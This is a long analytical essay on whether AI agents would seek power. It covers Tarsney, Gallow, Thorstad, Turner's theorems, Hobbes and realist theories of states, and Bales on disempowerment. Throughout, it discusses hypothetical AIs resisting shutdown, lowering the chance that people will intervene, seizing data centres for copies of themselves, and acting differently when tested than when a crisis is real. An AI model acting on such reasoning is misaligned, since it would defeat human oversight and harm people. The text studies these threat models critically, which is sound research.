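An example with three outcomes illustrates interiority. In the weaker position, the agent can give any outcome it chooses a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. In the stronger position, it can give its chosen outcome 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Whatever the agent wants most, it does better in the stronger position. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the weaker position is worth 0.625 and the stronger one 0.85. To reach the stronger position, it would accept a risk of up to about 26% of immediately getting the worst outcome instead.

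Relabelling lets us compare many more positions, but it weakens the conclusion. Tarsney's counterexample has three outcomes, A, B and C. Going up gives them chances of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), in that order. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the names of A and B, the upper lottery becomes the first of the lower two, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers A to B will go up and one that prefers B to A will go down, and a random agent is equally likely to be either, because the extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

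Several of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom describe fit this scheme with some idealisation. Survival gives an agent at least as much power as destruction, because a destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and a surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money and computers may give it more options for every possible end, although Tarsney thinks this takes more idealisation, since few resources are useful for all of them.

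### Choices that power cannot rank

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they may fit none of the four relations. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can cover all the cases these relations miss and still predict what a random agent will do.

An agent faces four possible outcomes and can choose between two kinds of control. It can rule out one outcome, which leaves each of the other three with a 1/3 chance, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6.

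An easily pleased agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. If it rules out the bad outcome, it is sure to get 1. If it boosts a good outcome instead, the bad one still has a chance of 1/6, so the agent's expected utility is 5/6. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Ruling out a bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1/3, while boosting the good one gives it 1/2.

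The definition of a random agent doesn't determine whether easily pleased or hard-to-please agents are more common. We could assume that nearly all agents are of either kind and still meet every condition. A complete ranking of positions by power would have to place ruling out above boosting, below it or level with it, and each choice would give a false prediction under at least one of these assumptions. Even if each utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, neither option is preferred more often. The agent prefers to rule an outcome out exactly when its two middle outcomes are worth more together than its best and worst, which happens half the time.

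Absolute power escapes this problem, because no agent could do better in any other position. Suppose that an agent falls slightly short of it, and can give any outcome it likes a chance of 97%, which leaves 1% for each of the others:

| Agent | Rule one outcome out | Boost one outcome | Near-absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hard to please | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

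The hard-to-please agent would gain enormously from near-absolute power. An easily pleased agent that can already rule out the only outcome it dislikes would lose 0.01 units by trading that ability for near-absolute power. Any agent that would lose by such a trade is already within 0.03 units of the best it could hope for, so we can predict that near-absolute power will attract almost any agent that isn't already close to satisfied. That power may still not be worth a large sacrifice or risk.

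The prediction is much weaker in a world with many powerful agents. Tarsney notes that even the most powerful people today can't aspire to anything like absolute power. Pursuing power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. The choice is then between different mixtures of control, which we can't always rank by power.

### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives an imaginary superintelligence random desires, but finds much less convergence. This is largely because Gallow counts the agent's own choice as part of the outcome. An AI that wants digits of pi might dislike interrupting its calculations to disempower humanity, and Gallow does not want to rule that out by assumption.

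In a small example of the effect, an agent can either die or survive and choose between doing nothing and doing something. In Tarsney's framework, with the same idealisation as before, doing nothing leads to the same outcome as dying, so no agent has a reason to prefer death. Half prefer survival because they want to do something, and the rest are indifferent and choose at random, so 75% survive. In Gallow's framework, dying and surviving to do nothing are different outcomes with independent values. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so only two-thirds of agents choose survival and the other third prefer death.

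Neither assumption fits every agent. An agent that only wants to maximise titanium cubes would not care how it got them, so Gallow's method exaggerates the variety of preferences it could have. If an agent has scruples about how it gets things, Tarsney's main results leave out something important. Tarsney recognises this and thinks that an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power would rule out any prediction with probability 1. But if we know nothing about an agent, an attraction to power seems as likely as an aversion, so the weaker predictions might still hold.

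One of the three biases Gallow finds is toward acts that leave less to chance, at least if the agent's desires follow a bell curve. The value of an act is an average over its possible results, and averages of many random values tend to lie near the middle. An act with one certain result is more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad, so it is more often the best choice. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the agent's probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

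A random agent is also biased, in many decisions, towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits it to a third. If the prizes have independent random values, keeping its desires is the better choice two-thirds of the time, because it gets the better of two prizes instead of a single one. This fits Bostrom's prediction, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

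Finally, the agent favours choices that lead to further choices. If it can take one prize, and a different one is offered on each of 26 days, the first day's prize is the best only once in 26 times, so the agent will usually wait. But this is not a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option and end the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent that has random desires and can commit itself to a plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing.

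Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. The biases that do exist don't clearly favour human extinction, because killing everyone might be an unpredictable project and a world without other people might offer an agent fewer choices. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

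These results make it hard to predict extinction just by assuming that an AI's goals are random. They are less reassuring about an AI whose goal we partly know. If it wants to finish a ten-year project, we can tell that being shut down next week would be a setback without counting its possible goals.

### Three objections from Thorstad

Thorstad thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not support the strong claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. If an AI were already trying to disempower people, a theorem about avoiding shutdown would help explain why an attempt to switch it off might fail, but not why the AI was trying to disempower anyone in the first place.

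The definition of power does not close this gap, since an agent might want more power in order to save whales or help people. Turner and his co-authors could say that an agent needs everyone else's resources to keep its options open, but that would be a further argument. Thorstad's objection seems right. An agent that resists shutdown does conflict with the people trying to shut it down, but it might do no more than lock a door to keep them out, and the model does not show how far the conflict would go.

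In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each of the two rooms, so the theorem implies that under most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as good as entering either room. If a patient agent with independent random rewards could settle in any of ten states outside Dreamland or ninety inside, it would choose Dreamland 90% of the time.

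Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then we could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling the AI about it. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting 41 sheep and counting 42, and would treat all of Dreamland much like shutdown. That reply is more plausible, but they would have to give up the counting argument to make it. If ninety states can matter no more than one, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is one state and staying on leads to many.

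Part of the argument still holds if we make an assumption about the AI's goals. Many goals that people might give an AI, such as making money or proving theorems, depend on the state of the outside world and not on the number of sheep. An agent with such a goal would have a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland. But the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need so few assumptions about goals.

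The last objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show which other values it could easily have had. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a value function that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would increase the number of shuffles that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that prefers shutdown to harming people might have been trained long and carefully, and such training might never produce most shuffles of its values.

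Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice and that designers try to choose good reward functions. So "most reward functions" is a statement about a mathematical set, and we need evidence about training to turn it into a probability. Krakovna and Kramar begin to account for training by considering only goals that fit the training rewards. Such a goal can still lead to trouble in a new situation, but how often this happens depends on which of these goals training tends to produce.

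### Reward and what a trained system pursues

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the original theorems, predicted in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Two months later, he raised a further problem in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), an essay that makes it much harder to apply the theorems to systems trained by reward.

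The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing its task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, it would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Turner doubts that ordinary training produces such agents. Common methods run a neural network, observe which actions come before a reward, and adjust the network to make those actions more likely. Reward changes the network but need not become its goal. Similarly, a child whose parents praise piano practice may come to love music and care little about praise.

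If Turner is right, we can't learn what a trained AI will do by asking which policy would collect the most reward. Even if nearly every reward function has an optimal policy that avoids shutdown, training with one of those functions could produce a system that is indifferent to shutdown. It could just as easily produce a system that resists shutdown in pursuit of some other goal.

The warning applies to some kinds of training much more than others. Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the world. Other algorithms search explicitly for actions with high predicted reward. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

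This problem also affects the later theorems less. Turner and Tadepalli mention it, and speculate that different rewards might give a trained system different internal goals. Changing the reward could then still redirect the system towards outcomes that require power, even if the system never cared about reward. Turner now considers the focus on optimal policies misleading, but still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that a planning system represents internally.

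### What survives

The theorems refute the suspicion, which Turner and colleagues set out to test, that worries about power-seeking come only from imagining machines with human instincts. The agents in these models prefer to stay on, without any fear of death or love of power, because under many reward functions they can reach the best outcomes only by staying on.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that has a settled goal and needs time to achieve it. If people might revoke the goal before then, and the agent sees no benefit in their corrections, that risk lowers its expected success. Other things being equal, the agent therefore benefits from anything that makes people less likely to intervene. This conclusion is about one agent with one goal, so it does not depend on random goals, and objections about shuffling do not affect it. It fails for an agent that is unsure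 of its goal and expects people to correct its mistakes.

The theorems do not establish how probable a dangerous AI is. Their odds come from assumptions about random values, and Dreamland shows how easily a different list of states can reverse them. Estimating the real probability would require evidence about what goals training produces. The sceptics need that evidence too. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to learn decent values from imperfect training, but a theorem's failure to show otherwise is not evidence that it will. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

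We can also learn little from the theorems about how much an agent would sacrifice for power, and the takeover inequality shows that a lot depends on that amount. Clark accepts that we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing it has an incentive of unknown size.

Turner and colleagues' main model includes obstacles such as ghosts and locked rooms, but no other agents with goals or plans. They acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will disempower others.

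## The comparison with sovereigns and rival claimants

Political thinkers have long asked what happens when several agents want power and each can act to stop the others. They wrote about people and states, but they dealt directly with the rivals that the theorems leave out. Some writers on AI borrow from them, as Goldstein does from realist theories of states.

In this comparison, a sovereign is the person or body with the highest political authority in a state. Governments also use the word for "sovereign AI" programmes, which aim to give a country its own models and data centres so that it does not depend on foreign companies. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "sovereign" for an AI that acts on its own initiative towards broad, long-term goals, unlike an "oracle", which only answers questions, or a "genie", which carries out one command and waits for the next. Neither such a programme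 nor such an AI necessarily rules over anyone.

### Power for the sake of safety

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines power as a person's present means of getting some apparent future good. Like Tarsney's and Carlsmith's definitions, this leaves open what the person wants. In later chapters, he explains why people keep seeking more power. He denies that there is a final good that would end desire. He thinks people want one thing after another, and also want to be sure of getting whatever they will want later. He therefore attributes to everyone "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death.

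Hobbes attributes this to insecurity as well as greed. Some people hope for greater pleasures than they already have. Others would be content with moderate power, but cannot be sure of keeping what they have unless they get more.

In Hobbes's state of nature, people are insecure because they are roughly equal. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Anyone who plants a field and builds a house must expect a group to come and take them, and the robbers are then in the same danger from the next group. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable protection is to strike first and subdue as many people as possible, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others who would be happy with modest holdings then have to expand too, because they could not survive for long by defence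 alone.

Suppose two farmers each have land worth 100 and neither has any use for more. One of them could seize the other's farm at a cost of 10, with a 5% chance of failing and losing everything. Attacking is therefore worth 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85. Waiting is worth 90 if there is a 10% chance that the neighbour will attack and take everything, but only 80 if the chance is 20%. The farmer therefore attacks if the chance is above 15%. The neighbour can do the same sum, so each farmer's fear of being attacked makes him more likely to attack the other.

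Hobbes's argument closely resembles the argument for instrumental convergence. His farmer subdues the neighbours because he can't enjoy his farm if they kill him, much as Omohundro's chess machine tries to avoid being switched off so that it can keep playing chess. Neither has to want power for its own sake. Hobbes thinks some people do fight for glory, but he lists this separately from fighting for gain and for safety.

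The two arguments differ in how much power they give an agent reason to seek. A machine that wanted as many titanium cubes as possible would gather titanium even if it were alone in the universe, but Hobbes's farmer, alone on an island with plenty to eat, would have no one to subdue. Even among rivals, the farmer has a reason to stop once nobody else is a threat. Hobbes says that kings who have made themselves safe, by laws at home and wars abroad, turn to other desires, such as fame, ease or flattery. His argument therefore gives an AI a reason to seek a decisive strategic advantage, but no reason to use every star it can reach. The two arguments differ less for an AI that, like Bostrom's paperclip counter, always finds some remaining doubt worth reducing.

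### A right to everything

Hobbes also held that everyone in this condition has a right to everything, even to one another's bodies. By a right of nature he means only a liberty to do whatever one judges necessary to stay alive, not an entitlement that others must respect. Two people can therefore have a right to the same field without contradiction. Each may take it without doing wrong, and neither has a duty to leave it to the other, but their rights don't settle who should have it.

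The right to everything would do no harm if there were enough of everything. Two people become enemies when they want something they cannot both have and no law or duty holds them back. Hobbes calls this a state of war even when nobody is fighting, as long as people are known to be ready to fight. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. By this definition, people and an AI could be at war before either had attacked.

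If Hobbes is right, an AI and people with no common authority over them could not treat each other unjustly, even if the AI took the people's land or the people switched it off. Many philosophers would reject this because they think people have entitlements that do not depend on government. But the conflict over the land would be the same no matter who is right about justice.

Hobbes thinks reasonable people would give up their right to everything if others did the same, but someone who gave it up alone would become easy prey. Nor can people rely on promises, since people keep their word out of fear of what will happen if they break it. The same difficulty makes a treaty between humanity and a fast-improving AI hard to keep. Hobbes's solution is a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

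### Why the ruler cannot share

In Part II of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, people create this ruler by agreeing with one another to accept one person or assembly as sovereign and to treat everything the sovereign does as their own act. The sovereign makes the laws and property rules, judges disputes, decides on war and peace, commands the army, raises money, appoints officials and controls which doctrines people may teach. The sovereign promises the subjects nothing in return. If there were such a promise and the subjects said the sovereign had broken it, nobody would have the authority to judge the dispute, and they would be back to fighting.

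Hobbes allows a sovereign to give away minor powers, such as coining money, but he argues that the main powers depend on one another. A ruler needs an army to enforce the courts' verdicts, and needs the power to raise money to pay the army. Hobbes blames the English Civil War on the belief that these powers were divided among the King, the Lords and the Commons. He also rejects setting a judge over the sovereign, arguing later in *Part II* that the judge would be a new sovereign, who would need a judge in turn, and so on without end.

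The French jurist Jean Bodin had reached the same conclusion in 1576. His *Six Books of the Commonwealth* defines sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power of a state. In the second book, he considers a state where the people appoint officials and control spending, the nobles make laws and decide on war, and everyone owes allegiance to a supreme magistrate who hears final appeals. The nobles could forbid people to swear allegiance without their consent, and the magistrate could forbid people to obey the nobles. Bodin thinks only fighting could settle who had the final say. He cites Denmark, which never had a secure peace after its king had to share power with the nobility.

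Sovereignty in this sense is the authority to make final decisions, not total control. Bodin's rightful king obeys the laws of God and nature and leaves his subjects their liberty and property. Hobbes's subjects judge for themselves what to do where the law sets no rule. Such rulers are closer to Bostrom's singleton, which need not manage everything, than to an agent with absolute power.

The doctrine that sovereignty is indivisible fits even political authority poorly. In *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty*, Bartelson (2011) reports the long-standing objection that modern states have almost always divided sovereignty in practice. He thinks early modern writers took the idea of indivisibility from geometry, and quotes a French author of 1632 who held that sovereignty was no more divisible than a point. Defining sovereignty as indivisible would not show that sharing power leads to war.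 Bodin might have cited the American Civil War as evidence that it does, but the United States has had only one civil war since 1789, when it began dividing power between a president, a congress and courts.

The argument does show that two agents can't both have final authority over the same question. If an AI orders engineers to keep a power station running and a government orders them to shut it down, the engineers can obey only one. But the AI and the government could each have final authority over different power stations. The bargaining model explains why they might prefer this division to a fight. Bodin overlooks this possibility when he says that only arms can settle the matter. An AI that wanted to be certain of every outcome would still regard the division as second best.

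Hobbes's endless series of judges is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence with a stronger AI, because they would need something to control the stronger one. Constitutions avoid the regress by having several bodies check one another, with none above the rest. People could try to arrange AIs this way too, but it would work only if the AIs did not join forces and no single one became stronger than all the others together.

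### States with no ruler above them

Hobbes thought that kings already lived in the condition he described. They watch each other like gladiators with their weapons drawn, behind forts and garrisons, and send spies into neighbouring countries. Modern realists, a school of thought in international relations, also begin from the fact that states have no common ruler. John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) is the best-known statement of the version called offensive realism. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, lists its five assumptions:

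1. There is no government above states.
2. Great powers have some ability to attack one another.
3. States can never be sure of other states' intentions.
4. The main goal of great powers is survival, meaning that they keep their territory and run their own affairs, because they need this to achieve anything else.
5. Great powers are rational. They understand their surroundings and plan strategically.

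Mearsheimer concludes that the best way for a state to survive is to be the most powerful one. Great powers therefore seek hegemony, which means dominating every other state. Because sending armies across oceans is very hard, they settle for dominating their own region and prefer that no other state dominates another region. They behave this way even if none of them began with aggressive aims.

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the main work of defensive realism, thought that states seek only enough power to be safe. A balance of power, in which no state can overpower the rest, is enough to keep them safe. A state that seeks more power gives the others a reason to arm themselves and ally against it.

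Several critics have pointed out that Waltz makes nearly the same assumptions as Mearsheimer. If so, something else must explain why Mearsheimer's states are much more ambitious than Waltz's. Slenzok argues that Mearsheimer treats survival as a goal that no amount of anything else can outweigh.

This matters because governments have other uses for their money. Suppose spending 5 more units a year on its army would reduce a government's chance of losing its independence that year from 1% to 0.5%. If independence is worth 600, the extra safety is worth 0.005 × 600 = 3, and the government would do better to spend the 5 units on schools. Extra safety is also worth less the more safety a state already has. Slenzok thinks rational leaders might well be content with their country being a regional power like Turkey, without trying to dominate everyone else.

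A state may not need to stay independent to achieve its people's goals. Companies often do better after a merger, and North Koreans would probably benefit if South Korea annexed their country. The leaders who decide on wars also have their own interests. They usually survive a defeat, and most of the harm falls on other people.

Slenzok also separates the claim that hegemony would be good to have from the claim that it is worth trying to get. Thorstad finds the same gap between the claim that power would help agents and the claim that they would pursue it. Of the five bids for hegemony that Mearsheimer describes, four ended in disaster: those of Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II, Germany under Hitler, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were exceptionally weak. Five cases are too few to estimate the odds of a future bid, but they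 show that a state can destroy itself while pursuing safety.

A state can be unsure of a rival's intentions and still know something about them. Canadians can't be certain that the United States won't invade, yet they have good reason to think it won't. This counts against an answer Mearsheimer could give, that states have to assume the worst about their rivals. Slenzok adds that states could not plan strategically, as Mearsheimer's fifth assumption requires, if they had no idea what other states wanted.

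His case is strongest where it relies on ordinary trade-offs, because every government has a limited budget. He admits that some of his other arguments, such as those about why voters and leaders neglect the national interest, use disputable economic theories.

### Which kind of state a superintelligence would resemble

Slenzok's main criticism is convincing about states, but it might not apply to an AI. It is implausible that security has absolute value for a country, which also has to pay for things like schools. Bostrom's paperclip counter has no such competing needs, so its security could have absolute value. An AI that also cared about people's freedom, or had other projects to finish, would face trade-offs more like a government's.

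A single AI might also be closer than any state to the unified, rational actor that realists imagine, because it would have no elections to win and no generals protecting their careers. An AI made up of thousands of copies with different tasks and information would fit that description less well.

An AI whose goals conflicted with human interests would not need to assume the worst about people, because developers say openly that they want to be able to correct or switch off such systems. People would have a harder time judging the AI's intentions, because they would lack the long shared history that reassures Canadians. But they can run the AI through thousands of simulated crises to see what it does, which diplomats can't do with a foreign government. These tests are useful only if the AI behaves the same way when it believes the crisis is real.

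Whether the AI behaved more like Waltz's states or Mearsheimer's would depend largely on whether others could combine to stop it. An AI slightly ahead of its competitors would be in much the same position as Germany or Japan. Other AIs, companies and governments could ally against it, so it might be safer if it did not provoke them. As its lead grew, an alliance would deter it less. Oceans would not confine it to one region, because it could work through computer networks anywhere. With a decisive strategic advantage, it would no longer resemble either kind of state, since both theories are about great powers that can do each other serious harm.

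### Where the comparison breaks down

The farmers' calculation does not depend on any fact specific to humans. It supports the general conclusion that agents who can hurt one another, cannot trust one another and have no common ruler may compete for power even if none of them values it. The comparison can only suggest that a superintelligence would be in this position, because an AI would differ from people and states in several important ways.

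The most important difference is that Hobbes assumes rough equality. A king has to sleep, and a servant with a knife can kill him. A superintelligence might run on computers in many countries, so that no single strike could destroy it. But the safer it was, the less reason it would have to seek power for safety's sake. A farmer who faces only a 1% chance of attack stays at home rather than attacking first. Insecurity would therefore be a strong motive only while the AI still had dangerous rivals. After that, it would need another reason to seek more power, such as fear of future rivals or an insatiable goal.

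Hobbes considers extreme inequality of power in another chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature* (Standard Ebooks). He argues that people set up sovereigns by agreement only because no one was strong enough to rule everyone by force. If one man's power had been irresistible, he would have had no reason not to rule as he saw fit, and his dominion would have been natural and needed no one's consent. Hobbes uses this argument to explain why God may make even innocent people suffer, as Job did.

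By the same reasoning, an AI that nobody could resist would have a right to rule, which few people today would accept. The passage is also a poor guide to how an AI would behave. Hobbes says that God has no ends, so God has no need to compete with people for land or sunlight, but an AI would have ends and might need both.

People also have motives for peace that an AI might lack. Hobbes says they fear death, want a comfortable life, and hope to earn one through their own work. A program with backup copies could lose one with little harm to its goals. It might prefer peace for another reason, such as the risk of losing all its copies, but we cannot assume it shares the motives that lead Hobbes's people to accept a ruler.

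Hobbes's subjects authorise their sovereign, but an AI that seized control would lack that authority. Its position would be closer to that of the conqueror Hobbes describes. *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* (Standard Ebooks) describes defeated people who promise to obey the victor in exchange for their lives and bodily freedom. Hobbes thinks the promise binds them even though they make it out of fear. People who choose a sovereign also act out of fear, but they fear one another rather than the ruler. Whether a forced promise can make a government legitimate is a separate moral question.

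Even Hobbes held that victory alone does not create a right to rule. In his view, a captive in chains has promised nothing and may justly escape or kill the captor. An AI that destroyed every human means of resistance without offering terms would have captives rather than subjects, and Hobbes would say they were still at war with it. His conqueror offers terms partly because servants are useful, but an AI with enough robots might not want human servants.

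States also find it hard to absorb what they conquer. In *Part II*, Hobbes lists an insatiable appetite for more territory among the diseases of a state, and says that conquests are often a burden and safer to lose than to keep. Mearsheimer counts nationalism, as well as water, among the limits on expansion. A province that yields 100 a year and costs 120 to hold makes its conqueror poorer. An AI that captured a data centre could fill it with copies of itself, which would have no old loyalties and, if the copying worked properly, would share its goals. If the data centre also yielded 100 a year but cost only 5 to hold, the AI would gain 95. But it would depend on the people it had conquered for electricity, repairs and new chips until it could supply these itself.

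That dependence helps protect the subjects of powerful rulers. Hobbes observes that the rivalry between kings does not make their subjects miserable, because the kings' preparations for war keep their subjects' industry going. He also thinks a sovereign gains nothing by weakening the people whose strength the state relies on. An AI that needed engineers to keep its power stations running would have the same reason to protect them, but that reason would disappear once its own machines could do the work.

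## Whether total control leaves room for the claims of others

An AI that no longer needed human workers could still let people run their own lives. Total control leaves room for rival demands only if two agents can control the same thing at once. It would conflict with people's entitlements if they are owed a share of control even when a ruler treats them well.

### Why two agents cannot both be sure of getting their way

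An AI and people cannot both have the power to secure any outcome they like, whatever the other does. If they did, the AI would have a plan that guaranteed a particular forest would be gone next year, and people would have a plan that guaranteed it would still be standing. If both carried out their plans, the forest would be both gone and standing, which is impossible.

Near-absolute power leaves people almost as little control as absolute power would. If the AI can give any outcome it chooses at least a 97% chance, whatever people do, then people cannot guarantee any outcome more than a 3% chance. The AI could aim for an incompatible outcome, and the chances of two incompatible outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%.

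Tarsney's deferential friends can each have any pizza they like, but this doesn't contradict the proof. Tarsney counts what someone can bring about given how the others are actually disposed to act, while the proof is about what someone could bring about even if the others resisted. Any of the friends could block another's choice, but none of them would. So they can all have absolute power in Tarsney's sense, as long as no two of them try to use it at the same time for different pizzas.

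Each friend has real power, but only as long as the others keep giving way. The same would be true of people living with a superintelligence as meek as the friends. They could get whatever they asked for, which would make them extremely powerful by Tarsney's definition. But if the AI ever stopped deferring, they would lose that power and have no way to get it back.

If nobody defers and power is rivalrous, an agent that seeks power will also seek, to some extent, to disempower others. Tarsney leaves the question of exactly when this happens to later work.

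### How better play makes power scarce

In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, with Alexander Turner as mentor, proved a theorem about games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so that one player can gain only at another's expense. A player's power here is the best expected reward they could get against the strategies the others are using, averaged over the goals the player might have. The players' powers add up to at least the fixed total, and to exactly that total only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

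In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Anna wins 1 if the coins match, Ben wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. If both choose at random, neither can improve on an even chance, so each has a power of 1/2 and their powers add up to 1. If Anna always shows heads while Ben still chooses at random, her power is still 1/2, because she can't improve her chances against a random opponent. Ben's power is 1, because he could win every round by showing tails. Their powers now add up to 1.5, although the prize is still worth 1.

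The proof follows the same reasoning. The rewards that players expect always add up to the fixed total. Each player's power is at least as large as the reward they expect, since they could keep playing as they are. If their power adds up to more than the fixed total, the excess is reward that players could gain by playing differently. Ben expects 1/2 but could get 1, so the excess is 1/2. Similarly, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each makes mistakes that the other could exploit but doesn't.

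Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at taking their opportunities. Unlike a clumsy AI, a superintelligence would leave people few openings. But the theorem behind this conclusion applies only when agents are totally opposed. People and an AI rarely would be, because a war between them would destroy things that both could use.

At the opposite extreme, all the players have identical rewards. Stavrianos suspects that each player then has as much power as if they could choose everyone's actions, but this can't be right unless the players can coordinate. Suppose two friends want to meet and would be equally happy in either of two cafés, but they can't phone each other and each picks a café at random. Neither can raise the chance of meeting above 1/2, even though they want the same thing. Similarly, an AI that shared all our goals could still leave us with little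 power if we couldn't know what it was about to do.

### Goals that compete without being opposed

Grace gives an example of goals that are neither identical nor opposed. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably at odds.

Suppose one person wants 100 objects painted and another wants the same objects cut into cubes. Painting an object takes one unit of energy, and so does cutting it into a cube. With 200 units, both people can have everything they want. With 150, painting every object would leave enough energy for only 50 cubes. Even with 200 units, either person might want to keep some in reserve in case of accidents, which would leave too little for the other. If they could also keep making new objects forever, no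 amount of energy would be enough for both.

Edouard Harris found a similar rivalry in computer simulations. In the smallest, two agents representing a human and a powerful AI move around a three-by-three grid. Each can be in any of the nine cells, so there are 81 joint positions. Each agent gets a random reward for every joint position. The human agent first learns the best way to move while the AI moves at random. Harris then fixes the human agent's behaviour and trains the AI to do as well as it can against that behaviour. Harris repeats this for many sets of rewards and measures each agent's power at a joint position as the average future reward it can expect from there.

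When the two agents had identical rewards, any position that was good for one was equally good for the other, and the correlation between their powers was 1. The human had slightly more power when the AI was in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914), because the AI made better use of the centre for both of them.

When the human's and the AI's rewards were independent, the correlation between their powers was about −0.5. The human had the most power when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, where the AI had fewer options. Harris also tried mixtures of identical and independent rewards, and the correlation between the agents' powers rose to zero only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. So on this grid, agents with unrelated goals got in each other's way, and preventing this took some deliberate overlap in their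 goals.

Harris found negative correlations again in a maze with 31 cells and 961 joint positions. In a version where the agents could not occupy the same cell, short-sighted agents were less opposed because both did badly when next to each other, but far-sighted agents were more opposed because the AI had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead end.

Harris describes these results as existence proofs, not a systematic study. The set-up also favours conflict. The human can't adapt to the AI or bargain with it, so some of its losses come from habits it learned in a different environment. The AI is dominant by design, so the model is a poor guide to how two roughly equal sides would interact. Each agent's reward also depends as much on the other's position as on its own, which isn't true of most people's goals. The −0.5 figure therefore can't be applied to people and real AIs,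 but the experiments do show that agents can become rivals without hostile goals.

### What people would lose

Losing power to an AI could mean several things, some much worse than others. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power over people, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to do things. Having power over people requires that someone be subject to it, but one agent can gain the power to do things without another losing it. When a researcher cures cancer, for example, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before. The usual arguments for instrumental convergence concern the power to do things, so they do not directly show that an AI's gain would be humanity's loss.

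Bales then describes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the coach acts for their benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and worthwhile things to do. Disenfranchisement is humanity as a whole losing its influence over the direction of civilisation.

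An AI might want power over people in order to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. Bales points out that these reasons apply only to AIs in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A weaker AI could not control people, and a much stronger one might gain nothing from their work and have no reason to fear their resistance. Even an AI in this zone might do better by paying people than by forcing them.

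An AI far above the Goldilocks zone could still incapacitate people by taking the land and energy they live on, even if it had no interest in controlling them. How much it took would depend on how broad its goals were. An AI with one minute to advise on a share purchase needs very little, while one that wants to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, could always use more.

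People could be disenfranchised without suffering. Bales imagines that people keep most of the Earth while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The AIs might leave the Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons that would make an attack not worthwhile. Human lives could go very well, but humanity would have no say in almost everything that happened. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment. If the AIs had moral status and far outnumbered people, their greater influence might be just, but that would not mean people ought to create them.

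Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if AIs become as capable and insatiable as Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect, but considers the arguments for that expectation speculative.

### An all-powerful agent that respects everyone's wishes

A superintelligence that had absolute power but used it only as people wanted would still have to choose between conflicting wishes. If two families wanted the same house, it would have to disappoint one of them, and whatever rule it applied would be the kind of rule that governments make.

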